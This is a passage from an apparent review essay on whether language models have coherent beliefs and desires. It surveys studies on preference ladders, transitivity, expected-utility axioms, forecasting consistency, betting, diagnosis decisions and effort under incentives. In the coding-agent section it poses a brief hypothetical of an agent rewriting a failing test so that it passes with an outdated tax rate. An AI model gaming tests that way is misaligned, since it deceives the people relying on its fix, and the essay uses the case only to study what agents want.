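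Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, but it added only 2 to 4 points for Nemotron and Opus and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by almost 9. The researchers also limited the GPT-5.4 models to 150 or 200 tokens of output with reasoning on, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models, so the conditions weren't the same for every developer. Reasoning often seems to make preferences more coherent, though how much varies greatly between models.

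#### How severe the measure is

A single dip makes a whole curve fail. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 5 per cent chance of a dip, about 74 per cent of curves (0.95⁶) would pass, which is roughly what GPT-5.4 Mini scores with reasoning. On the same assumption, Nano's score without reasoning corresponds to a dip at about one step in five.

In another respect the measure is lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chooses the comparison statement has a win rate of zero at every step. That may be reasonable if the comparison statement describes something far more important, but it is no evidence that the model responds to the improvements. Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1 per cent of them passed, but only 58.0 per cent had a statistically significant upward trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. Reasoning reduced the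 share of curves with a significant trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of the improvement in their scores may come from flatter curves.

Models' answers look more coherent on a less demanding test. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a model's choice from the step and the comparison statement, then tested it on a fifth of the comparisons, which they had held out. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't, the formula assigned the higher probability to the first about 92 per cent of the time, on average. When they shuffled the steps before fitting, the figure was 66 per cent.

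On the strict version of the coherence premise, every dip in coherence counts against attributing desires to the models. On the explanatory version, it matters more that the steps help predict choices that weren't used to fit the formula. A utility function can do that even if it gets many details wrong. Ajayi and colleagues, however, think the models show regularities inherited from their training text rather than coherent values. They would change their minds if a model scored close to 100 per cent on every topic.

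Models answering without reasoning averaged 68 per cent on ladders about life and species, but only 40 per cent on religion and 38 per cent on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models scored lower on the last two topics because they reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and only three were about personal freedom, so a few badly written steps could have produced the difference.

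#### Models as authors and judges

Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and was also one of the models tested, so its high score may partly reflect a preference for its own wording. People reviewed the ladders and marked 35 for revision. Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked whether the steps were in the right order and whether each step changed only the intended property. On the second check, 9 of 146 ladders passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders unless they failed another check, so at least 91 of the final 100 had inconclusive results on the second check.

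This is not a serious problem, because the test does not rely on GPT-5.5's judgement of what is better. The researchers also asked each tested model to compare the steps of a ladder directly, and the models chose the higher step about 97 per cent of the time. If a model prefers the fifth step to the fourth, the fourth to some other statement, and that statement to the fifth, its preferences form a cycle, however GPT-5.5 ranks the steps and whatever else changed between them.

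Some doubt remains about neighbouring steps, which are the hardest to tell apart. A model that is right about 97.4 per cent of all pairs could be wrong about 9 per cent of neighbouring pairs if it makes all its mistakes there. Some dips may therefore come from steps that aren't clearly different, as the researchers acknowledge.

#### What temperature 0 rules out

At temperature 0, the ten repeats of a question should give the same answer, except when small numerical differences between runs change it, so the 20 trials are little more than two questions, one in each order. Most win rates were indeed close to 0 or 1. A typical dip therefore means that the model changed its answer completely in at least one order, and random sampling can't explain that.

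The parliament of rankings that Chawla and colleagues proposed doesn't easily explain the dips either. If a model mixes several rankings that all put the fifth step above the fourth, then any ranking that puts the fourth step above a comparison statement also puts the fifth above it. The fifth step must therefore win at least as often as the fourth, whatever weight each ranking gets. In this respect, a dip is stronger evidence of incoherence than the restaurant cycle, which a mix of three sensible rankings could produce.

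The dips could still occur if the wording of each step changes which ranking the model uses. Ajayi and colleagues similarly suggest that each comparison may activate a different response that is sensitive to how the options are described. The model could have fragmented desires, each guiding its choices under certain conditions, or habits tied to particular phrases. Distinguishing these would require predicting which wordings produce a dip.

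### Transitivity without averaging

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, measured five models' choices directly from token probabilities, without sampling. They gave each model pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety, so there were 21 pairs of principles to compare. The researchers used six sets of descriptions of differing severity and presented each set in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

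In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin tosses for each of the 21 pairs would fit a ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But the model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only 8 of the 60 cases, and a mixture of rankings could have produced its probabilities in only 13.

GPT-5.2 was the most coherent of the five models. Its likelier choices fitted a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and in 6 of those it always chose the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 0.9. DeepSeek V3.2's likelier choices fitted a ranking in 9 sets, but its probabilities didn't stay at or above 0.9 throughout any of them. All five models ran without reasoning because the researchers couldn't extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned.

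The rankings also depended on which description came first. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order changed the ranking or changed where the choices failed to fit a ranking. With one set of descriptions, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. The moral content was identical, so this difference is hard to interpret as a change of mind about morality.

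When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models had transitive majority choices that a mixture of rankings could also explain. Their rankings were very similar. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

Averaging a model's choices over the two orders in which options are presented can create a ranking that the model has in neither order. Suppose that in one order it chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.4. Its more likely choices then form a cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the other order, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, which form the opposite cycle. The averages are all 0.65, so the model seems to rank A above B above C.

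Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over orders, so this is a reason for caution about the utilities they fitted. An average that predicts new choices is useful even if no single set of answers matches it, but it is weaker evidence that the model has the ranking it implies and uses that ranking to choose.

Wasson and colleagues go too far when they argue that if no ranking fits a model's choices, we aren't justified in saying that it weighs moral values at all. Tversky's students weighed the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and their method still led some of them into cycles. A failure to fit any ranking does show that the model didn't choose by consulting one fixed ranking of the options. Fitting a ranking also wouldn't show that the model weighs moral values, since, as the researchers point out, a process with no moral content could produce one too.

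### The axioms of expected utility

Transitivity is one of four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to prove that an agent's preferences among gambles can be represented by expected utility. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models against all four:

- **Completeness** requires that an agent can compare any two options. The researchers asked each question twice with the options swapped, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. They counted it as a violation if the model changed its choice or said that it couldn't compare them.
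- **Transitivity** rules out cycles. The researchers asked separately about each pair in a group of three options, some of them about money and some about ethics.
- **Continuity** requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. The researchers offered a certain $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5. The model should switch to the gamble once and stay with it.
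- **Independence** requires that adding the same possibility to both options doesn't reverse the preference. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67 per cent chance of $30 to a 67 per cent chance of $20, if it gets $10 otherwise in both cases.

Models in reasoning mode complied with the axioms more often than models that answered immediately, and this held across developers and model sizes. Tak and colleagues concluded that estimating utilities for models without reasoning makes little sense, because these models often fail even basic requirements.

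Some of the four tests provide better evidence about desire than others. In the tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the model to maximise its money. A good score on these tests shows that the model can pursue a goal someone has given it, which requires understanding probabilities but not wanting money. In the tests of completeness and transitivity, the model often had no instructions about what to value, so the results are better evidence of its own preferences, if it has any.

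Even when a model's answers are coherent, they can conflict with its written reasoning. In one example, Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to choose between receiving $20 and receiving $30. In its reasoning, it went back and forth over whether an AI can receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then answered that it preferred the $30, though nothing in the reasoning suggested that it wanted the money. A test of the axioms would record a sensible preference and miss this conflict.

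The same model acted almost exactly as if it were maximising its average winnings when it was given the odds and no instructions about what to maximise. But it strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown one. People often do the same, and the theory mentioned earlier, on which an agent values a bet by the worst probability in a range, can explain it. This pattern is therefore stronger evidence against precise credences than against having beliefs at all.

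### Comparisons with people

Only a few of these measurements have a human baseline, and in the clearest comparison the model does better than people. In an experiment that Andrews cites, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods at various prices. They scored its choices with Afriat's index, which measures how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction.

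The shopper who bought more of whichever fruit cost more would score 0.8, because her choices stop conflicting only if her £5 budgets shrink to £4. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four kinds of decision, higher than people scored in similar experiments. But Andrews points out that the task involved only two goods and few budgets, and that tasks with more of both would give a model more chances to contradict itself. He also cites a study in which telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert made its choices much less consistent.

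Models did worse than people on tests of whether choices fit a mixture of rankings, but the models' test was stricter. When Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment, only one of 18 people made choices that were significantly inconsistent with a mixture, while 47 of the models' 60 sets of choices in the moral experiment were inconsistent with one. People give a limited number of answers, so researchers reject a mixture only if chance is an unlikely explanation for the inconsistency. Wasson and colleagues had the models' exact probabilities, so they could reject a mixture for any inconsistency, however small. If the probabilities of three choices in a cycle add up to 2.01, just over the limit of 2 for a mixture, the model fails, but a person with the same tendencies would almost certainly pass after 20 trials of each pair.

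A fair comparison would draw 20 answers per pair from each model's probabilities and apply the human test to those answers. The two experiments also used different material, money in one and morality in the other. Ajayi and colleagues collected no human data, so nobody knows what percentage of people's curves would pass their test.

### Probability judgements

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether models have coherent credences by asking them for the probabilities of future events. They wrote sets of logically related questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it won't, and asked the model each question separately. They checked the answers against ten rules of probability.

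They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts under a certain kind of market. For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, the profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is about 0.01 when p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, and the researchers chose that value as the threshold for counting a violation. When p is 0.89 and q is 0.01, the total is again 0.1 away from 1, but the profit is nearly six times as large. The measure gives more weight to errors near certainty because the difference between a 1 per cent and an 11 per cent chance matters more than the difference between 50 and 60 per cent.

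OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, often exceeded the threshold. The table shows five of the ten checks, for questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles.

| Rule | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If P implies Q, then Q is at least as likely as P | 27% | 18% |
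| The probability of "P and Q" fits those of P and Q | 24% | 23% |
| P times Q-given-P equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |

The model broke the rule about negation only slightly more often than it gave a different answer to a reworded question, so its incoherence may be largely instability. If a model's forecast moves by ten points whenever the question is rephrased, its forecasts for a claim and its negation will often not add up to 100%, even if it handles the word "not" perfectly. But in the three small models that Imel and Qi tested, negation mattered much more than paraphrase, so a violation alone doesn't reveal its cause.

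A sceptic can reply that this kind of instability is itself a serious problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats it as a form of incoherence in its own right, because two descriptions of the same event should have the same probability. If a model gives one description 0.5 and the other 0.6, no single set of credences fits both answers. But either a model with a vague credence of around 0.55 or one with no credence at all could give these answers.

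There is some evidence that coherent forecasts reflect knowledge. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that violated the rules less tended to be more accurate. For the rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between violations and forecast error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on those from news articles. We would expect this if a forecaster's coherence and accuracy both came from the same picture of the world. But for the rule about negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second. The researchers also tested a limited range of models, and part of the correlation may arise because better models do better at everything.

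A forecaster can also easily be coherent without knowing anything. One that gives every event a probability of 50 per cent never breaks the rules about negation and paraphrase, but nobody would say it believes anything about the election or the weather. Coherent probabilities are evidence of credences only if they also vary with the facts.

More recent work has also found substantial incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models to forecast events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Incoherence grew when the logical relationships between events were more complicated, and adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase it tenfold. An ideal forecaster would ignore such details, so a theory that attributes credences to the model has to explain why they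 affect its forecasts.

These tests concern belief more directly than the tests of preferences do, since a probability doesn't depend on what the model wants. But they measure only a model's stated probabilities. A model with steady internal estimates would still fail if it converted them into percentages unreliably, just as a person may have a good sense of the odds but be bad at putting numbers on them.

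### Whether training makes models more coherent

Training can reduce violations, though not always evenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the experiment by Chandak and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which the researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B only for good forecasts. They tested its consistency with the ten checks from Paleka and colleagues. The guaranteed profit from betting against the model fell by 15 per cent overall, by 75 per cent for the rule about "P and Q", and by 33 per cent for reworded questions, but the model became less consistent about negation. A second measure compares the violations with the random error expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulation. On that measure, the overall improvement was only 4 per cent.

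A later method, described in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), did better. Training improved both accuracy and every kind of consistency measured in each of three separate runs. The test questions, 243 from prediction markets and 1,344 from other datasets, were all published after the release of the underlying model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the model couldn't have learned the answers from its original training text.

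Another approach is to correct the model's answers afterwards. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts its forecasts until they fit together. If the model gives 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to a paraphrase, the program replaces both with about 0.55. The adjusted forecasts can still break the rule that paraphrases should get the same probability. If a paraphrase of the paraphrase gets 0.7, the program will answer about 0.55 to the first question and 0.65 to the second. Repeating the procedure reduced these violations further, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

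Correcting the forecasts makes them more coherent but doesn't change the model, so it gives us no new reason to attribute credences to the model. The program that makes the corrections contains information only about how the questions are related, not about the events, which weakens the case for attributing credences to the program and the model together. Training does change the model, but a model could learn merely to adjust its probabilities for a claim and its negation so that they add up to 1, without changing how it estimates what will happen.

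The best evidence that a model's coherence is not a mere trick would be improvement on rules and subjects its training never covered, together with more accurate forecasts. The outcome-trained model provides part of this evidence, since it came to break most of the rules less even though nobody rewarded it for obeying them. But it did worse on negation, so its forecasts may still not all come from a single set of credences.

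## Whether beliefs and desires predict what models do

On the explanatory version of interpretationism, coherent answers matter because they help us predict what a system will do. The case for attributing beliefs and desires to a model therefore depends on whether those beliefs and desires predict its actions, and whether they do so better than rival explanations. A weather forecaster's probabilities might always add up to 100 per cent, but if she left her umbrella at home whenever she forecast rain, we would wonder whether she believed her forecasts.

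### Updating and betting

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model some facts about a patient, such as age, weight or blood glucose, and used token probabilities to measure its credence that the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining facts and measured its credence again. They also measured how likely the model thought those remaining facts were if the patient had diabetes, and if not.

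Bayes' rule determines what the second credence should be. If a model starts at 0.3 and treats the new measurements as four times as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone without it, its odds should rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a credence of 0.63. Llama, the most consistent model, typically missed the correct credence by about 24 percentage points, and the others typically missed it by 33 to 50.

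These gaps don't show which of a model's numbers is wrong. A doctor with sensible beliefs about diabetes might still be bad at estimating how likely a particular set of measurements is, because that is hard to do. More worryingly, for every model except GPT-4o, the credences predicted the real diagnoses less well after the model had seen the extra measurements. But Pal and colleagues used the Brier score, which heavily penalises overconfidence. A forecaster who is right 60 per cent of the time and has a credence of 0.6 in each answer scores 0.24. If more information makes her right 70 per cent of the time but raises her credence to 0.99, her score worsens to 0.29. So the models may have become too confident without being wrong more often.

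In another experiment, the researchers asked models for their credences on open questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability, gave it a budget, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. In one version, the model had to maximise its expected winnings, so it should have staked everything whenever its credence differed from the price. In the other, it had to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, which calls for smaller bets. A model with credence p that can buy at a lower price m should then stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its budget. With a credence of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, it should stake a fifth.

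In the logarithmic version, most models' bets were further from the ideal bet for their credences than no bet would have been. In every version, each model chose the side its credence favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and several strong models, including the GPT models, chose the wrong side more often than the right one. Yet most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a coin toss.

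Random error can't explain why a model is wrong more than half the time. The models also usually bet on the same side in both versions, so something regular was guiding them. A model may have moved its credence towards the market's when it saw the price, but this wouldn't usually change which side to take. If it moves from 0.6 to 0.7 on seeing a price of 0.8, Yes is still overpriced and it should still bet on No. Two simple mistakes would do more to explain the results. A model might bet on whatever it expects to happen and ignore the price, as some racegoers do, or it might back the market's favourite. Two cases are enough to tell these rules apart:

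| Rule | Credence 0.6, price 0.8 | Credence 0.6, price 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the underpriced side | No | Yes |
| Bet on what the model expects | Yes | Yes |
| Bet on the market's favourite | Yes | No |

A model that followed the middle rule would bet poorly, but its beliefs would still guide its bets, which wouldn't be true of a model that followed the last rule. The overall match rates don't distinguish between these two rules.

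Some models bet more sensibly than others in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), an experiment with an invented currency. Qwen 3 Max Thinking made large bets when it had a clear advantage and tiny ones when it was unsure, though it once staked the minimum on every question in a round. Grok 4 Expert and Mistral Large 2 were more erratic.

Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed those answers. If credences guide behaviour, a model should defend its confident answers more often than its less confident ones. On a scale where +1 means that it always does so and −1 means the reverse, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 over four sets of questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. On one set of factual questions Llama scored −0.89, so it gave up its confident answers most readily. Credences therefore predicted responses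 to a challenge well for some models and badly for others.

### Could the stated probability be the belief behind the decision?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what a model wants. (They later retitled the paper *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.) In outline, it works like this:

1. Describe a patient to the model and ask how likely it is that the patient has a certain condition.
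2. In a separate conversation, give the same description and ask the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.
3. Group together the patients to whom the model gave the same probability.
4. Within each group, check whether the model diagnoses the condition more often in patients who really have it.

The model sees only the description, not the true diagnosis. If the probability it states is its real belief, that probability reflects everything it has learned from the description about whether the patient has the condition. Among patients for whom it states the same probability, its decisions should therefore be unrelated to whether they have the condition.

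Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 0.3 probability of having a condition, and 60 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 30 of those 60 and in 14 of the other 140. Of the 44 patients it diagnoses, 68 per cent have the condition, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. The model couldn't have separated the patients this well if it had treated all 200 as equally likely to be ill, so it must have used information that isn't reflected in the stated probability.

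This reasoning works whether the model thinks a missed diagnosis is a disaster or a minor error. Its priorities affect how many patients it diagnoses, but not whether it can tell the sick from the healthy within a group. The test also allows for risk aversion and some randomness in the model's choices. But a model can pass without having beliefs. If it stated probabilities and chose diagnoses at random, it would pass because its decisions would be unrelated to the truth.

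A further test is whether the model's decisions shift in one direction as its stated probability that the patient is sick rises. Suppose diagnosing a sick patient is better than ruling the condition out by 10 units of utility, and diagnosing a healthy one is worse by 2. If the stated probability is p, the expected advantage of diagnosing is 10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2. This rises with p, so the model should choose Yes over No more often as p rises. Other utilities would change the numbers, but the advantage would still be a straight line in p, so it would never rise and then fall.

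The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for structural heart disease and diabetes, and children who had a fever or wouldn't stop crying. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the stated probabilities didn't fully account for the relationship between the decisions and the truth.

Many of these failures were small. The researchers trained a program to predict each model's decisions from its stated probabilities, then added the true diagnosis and measured how much the prediction error fell. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, it fell by 0.2 per cent on diabetes, between 4 and 5 per cent on heart disease and fever, and 11.5 per cent on crying. The largest fall was 23 per cent, for DeepSeek on fever. Models did much better on the test of direction. The choice between Yes and No showed no significant reversals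 in 15 of the 16 combinations, all except Llama on diabetes. Choices that involved deferring were less regular.

A model could also fail the first test because its preferences differ between patients. If it is more willing to diagnose heart disease in older people, who more often have it, its decisions will be related to the truth even if it states its beliefs accurately. To allow for this, Yamin and colleagues also gave the prediction program the patients' descriptions. The true diagnosis still improved the program's predictions in 12 of the 16 combinations, and they concluded that the descriptions didn't fully explain the result. But the truth can affect a model's decision only through the description, which is all the model is given. A program that made perfect use of the description would predict the decision no better if it also had the true diagnosis. The remaining improvement therefore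 probably shows that the program made imperfect use of the descriptions.

The failures could also come from unsteady reporting. When the researchers asked for the same probability several times, the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a model's belief is steady but its reports vary, its decisions will reflect the belief better than any single report does. So the failures show that a stated probability isn't exactly the belief behind the decision, without ruling out that such a belief exists.

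Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent with one another. If half of the patients who fit a description smoke, and the probability of heart disease is 0.4 for the smokers and 0.2 for the others, it should be 0.3 for the whole group. The models often broke this rule by a wide margin, and those whose decisions best fit their probabilities followed it no better than the others. This counts against using incoherence as a test for belief, since a model's probabilities can break the rules and still predict its decisions well.

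### One credence behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for inconsistent answers by treating each answer as imperfect evidence of a belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each case, they asked 16 questions, three about probability and 13 that called for a decision.

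The researchers then assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single number between 0 and 1, the model's credence. They estimated this number for new cases from the probability questions alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

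Perhaps the number measures something cruder than a credence, such as how alarming a patient's record sounds. An alarming record might make a model both state a high probability and recommend a test. The bets help to decide between these explanations, because only a credence implies which bets a model should take. If a bet wins nine points when a patient has kidney disease and loses one point otherwise, it is worth taking when 9p − (1 − p) is above zero, which means the probability of disease, p, is above 10 per cent. If the prize is two points, the probability has to be above a third. A model with a credence of 0.2 should therefore take the first bet and refuse the second. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, switched between taking and refusing bets close to the right points, while weaker models moved in the right direction but often switched in the wrong place.

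The researchers also tested their formula in unfamiliar conditions. They fitted it to two of the three areas and two of the three ways of describing the stakes, then predicted decisions in the remaining area with the remaining description. The predictions were still very accurate for the most capable models, but much worse for weaker ones.

These results are far more favourable than those of Pal and colleagues, partly because the best models in the newer study are more advanced. The measures also differ. A model that accepted bets only at overly favourable odds would often refuse bets it should take, but it could still rank the cases perfectly. Smolin and Wilder also didn't show their models a market price that might have distracted them.

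In a blog post, Wilder, who worked on the paper by Yamin and colleagues, argues that predictability isn't enough for belief. A clock is perfectly predictable but has no beliefs, and if we can attribute any beliefs and desires, however strange, some will fit whatever a system does. He therefore thinks we need a standard for what a rational agent would do with a given belief, even though neither people nor models fully meet it. The bets provide such a standard because they determine in advance when a credence of 0.2 should lead to a Yes.

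Smolin and Wilder also investigated whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after a different piece of reasoning usually helped to predict an answer, but answers given after the same piece predicted it better. A model's view of a case therefore seems to be partly settled before the conversation and partly formed during it.

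This is good evidence for beliefs, but we can learn little from it about desires. The instructions defined what counted as a win, so the researchers didn't need to know what the model wanted for itself. They also tested only single decisions.

### Do preferred outcomes make models try harder?

People work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do too. They had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, choose between pairs of outcomes. Most of the outcomes involved saving the lives of people of different religions or nationalities, or of different animals, and the rest were public policies. Zhou and Ackerman then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, using the method Mazeika and colleagues used, and these functions predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

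The models then entered contests in which each had to write an essay, summarize a grant proposal, report on a technical failure, or translate a passage from Chinese. Each model was told in the prompt that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the entries without being told what was at stake.

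The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the writing's quality could vary and that the judges would notice.

| Entry whose win rate is given | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

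The first figure is so close to 50 per cent that it could be due to chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. The models were capable of writing better essays, because the appeal for effort improved their work.

These models ranked some outcomes far above others but did nothing extra to bring about the higher-ranked ones when they had the chance, which counts against their having desires as Stalnaker defined them. The utilities predicted which of two descriptions a model would choose but not how much it would do to bring an outcome about, which a desire should affect.

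The models might still have the desires but doubt that the sponsor exists, which would leave them no reason to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman can reply that harmful outcomes made the writing worse in a contest of the same kind. But training teaches models to avoid harmful requests, and harmful wording might affect their writing whether or not they believe the sponsor exists. The models might also try equally hard for every cause, as a conscientious translator would. The appeal for effort doesn't rule this out, because it may have worked as an instruction about what kind of text to write. For example, it made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average. Zhou and Ackerman didn't run the contest with people, so nobody knows how much a person's preference between two good causes would improve an essay.

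These defences explain why a desire might have had no effect here, but they aren't evidence that the desire exists. That evidence would have to come from some other action that the desire predicts, and there may be a little of it. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how motivated models say they are with their effort, performance and choice of tasks. Task choices need careful interpretation, because a model that picks a task may only be predicting that it will do well at it.

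### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald give a different argument for attributing beliefs and intentions to models, based on names that models invent. They compare a mindless program to a photocopier, in that its words inherit their meaning from human text. This comparison can cover even sentences nobody has written before, provided that the program is sensitive to what makes human sentences intelligible. But names that the model has just invented have no earlier meaning to inherit.

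Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who had criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and been executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had called him that before. Lederman and Mahowald think the problem is even clearer if a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, because those parts didn't exist before.

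On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If models have intentions, the theory applies to them without any changes. If they don't, the intention has to come from a person, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** But models without this training also seem able to use new names meaningfully.
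- **The developers.** But one team could build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another could build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second could name things.
- **The user who wrote the prompt.** But a program could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet nights. A reader could learn about the weather from it, yet the frog wouldn't be using the English word.

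They think the last option is the most promising for sceptics, who could also deny that the invented names refer to anything. They therefore conclude only that the examples should make us more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

For an interpretationist, the examples matter more if attributing the intention to the model helps predict its other answers. If the model means Robespierre, it should say that Starlight was born in Arras and trained as a lawyer, and it should name Robespierre every time someone regenerates its answer to "Who was Starlight?" Most of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. If the model sometimes named Saint-Just instead, it would have written a description that fits Robespierre without having had him in mind, like the player of twenty questions described by Shanahan and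 colleagues who never settled on an object.

### Coding agents

Agents that write software are the most natural cases for attributing beliefs and desires. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing files and running programs. It can take many steps without further instructions, and the result of each step is added to its context before the next.

Suppose a shop asks such an agent to find out why its website charges the wrong tax. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures. It inspects the code that rounds prices, corrects a mistake and runs the tests again. Two now pass, so it looks for the cause of the third failure and finds an old tax rate. We can explain this by saying that the agent wanted to fix the website, first thought that rounding was the problem, and changed its mind when one test still failed. We can also use this explanation to predict that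 it will probably update the rate and run the tests again.

This is better evidence of a goal than a choice between two descriptions, because the agent takes many different actions towards the same end and changes them as new information arrives. But a sceptic can point out that the training text contains many records of programmers fixing bugs. An agent that had learned the usual order of steps, with no belief about what was wrong, might behave the same way.

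Interfering with the agent's information would help settle this. If researchers secretly changed the test results so that the rounding code seemed to work from the start, an agent guided by beliefs should leave that code alone and look elsewhere. An agent following a routine might correct the rounding anyway. Researchers could also remove the usual testing tool. If the agent wants a working website, it should find another way to check its work, perhaps by calculating the tax on a few sample orders.

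It is harder to establish *what* an agent wants, because the goals of passing the tests and fixing the website predict the same behaviour until they require different actions. If the agent rewrites the third test so that it passes with the old tax rate, it was apparently trying to pass the tests and not to charge the right tax.

Goldstein and Levinstein think models' behaviour in games suggests they can make rich plans of this kind, but consider the evidence inconclusive. The experiments with bets and diagnoses don't settle the question either, because each decision in them is made separately. Smolin and Wilder call more extended tasks an important next step.

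### When explanations compete

The main rival explanation is that models follow patterns they have learned from text. Stated this generally, it fits whatever a model does, so we can't use it to predict whether the model will take a bet at nine to one or which file it will open. To make a prediction, we have to say which pattern the model will follow. If we describe the pattern as "whatever someone who thought that rounding was the problem would write next", we are still using beliefs and desires to make the prediction.

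Two explanations compete when they make different predictions, as in the case of Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small movements his questioners made when he reached the right number. Both arithmetic and responding to movements would produce correct answers when the questioner knew the answer, but Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't, as Pfungst's explanation predicted. An account of the nerves in the horse's eyes wouldn't have competed with Pfungst's explanation, because it would only have described how Hans noticed the movements.

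The next-token account is more like the account of the nerves, since a belief could be part of what makes some words more probable than others. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to statistical mechanics, where a description of a gas as a whole can be more useful than a description of its molecules, though both are correct.

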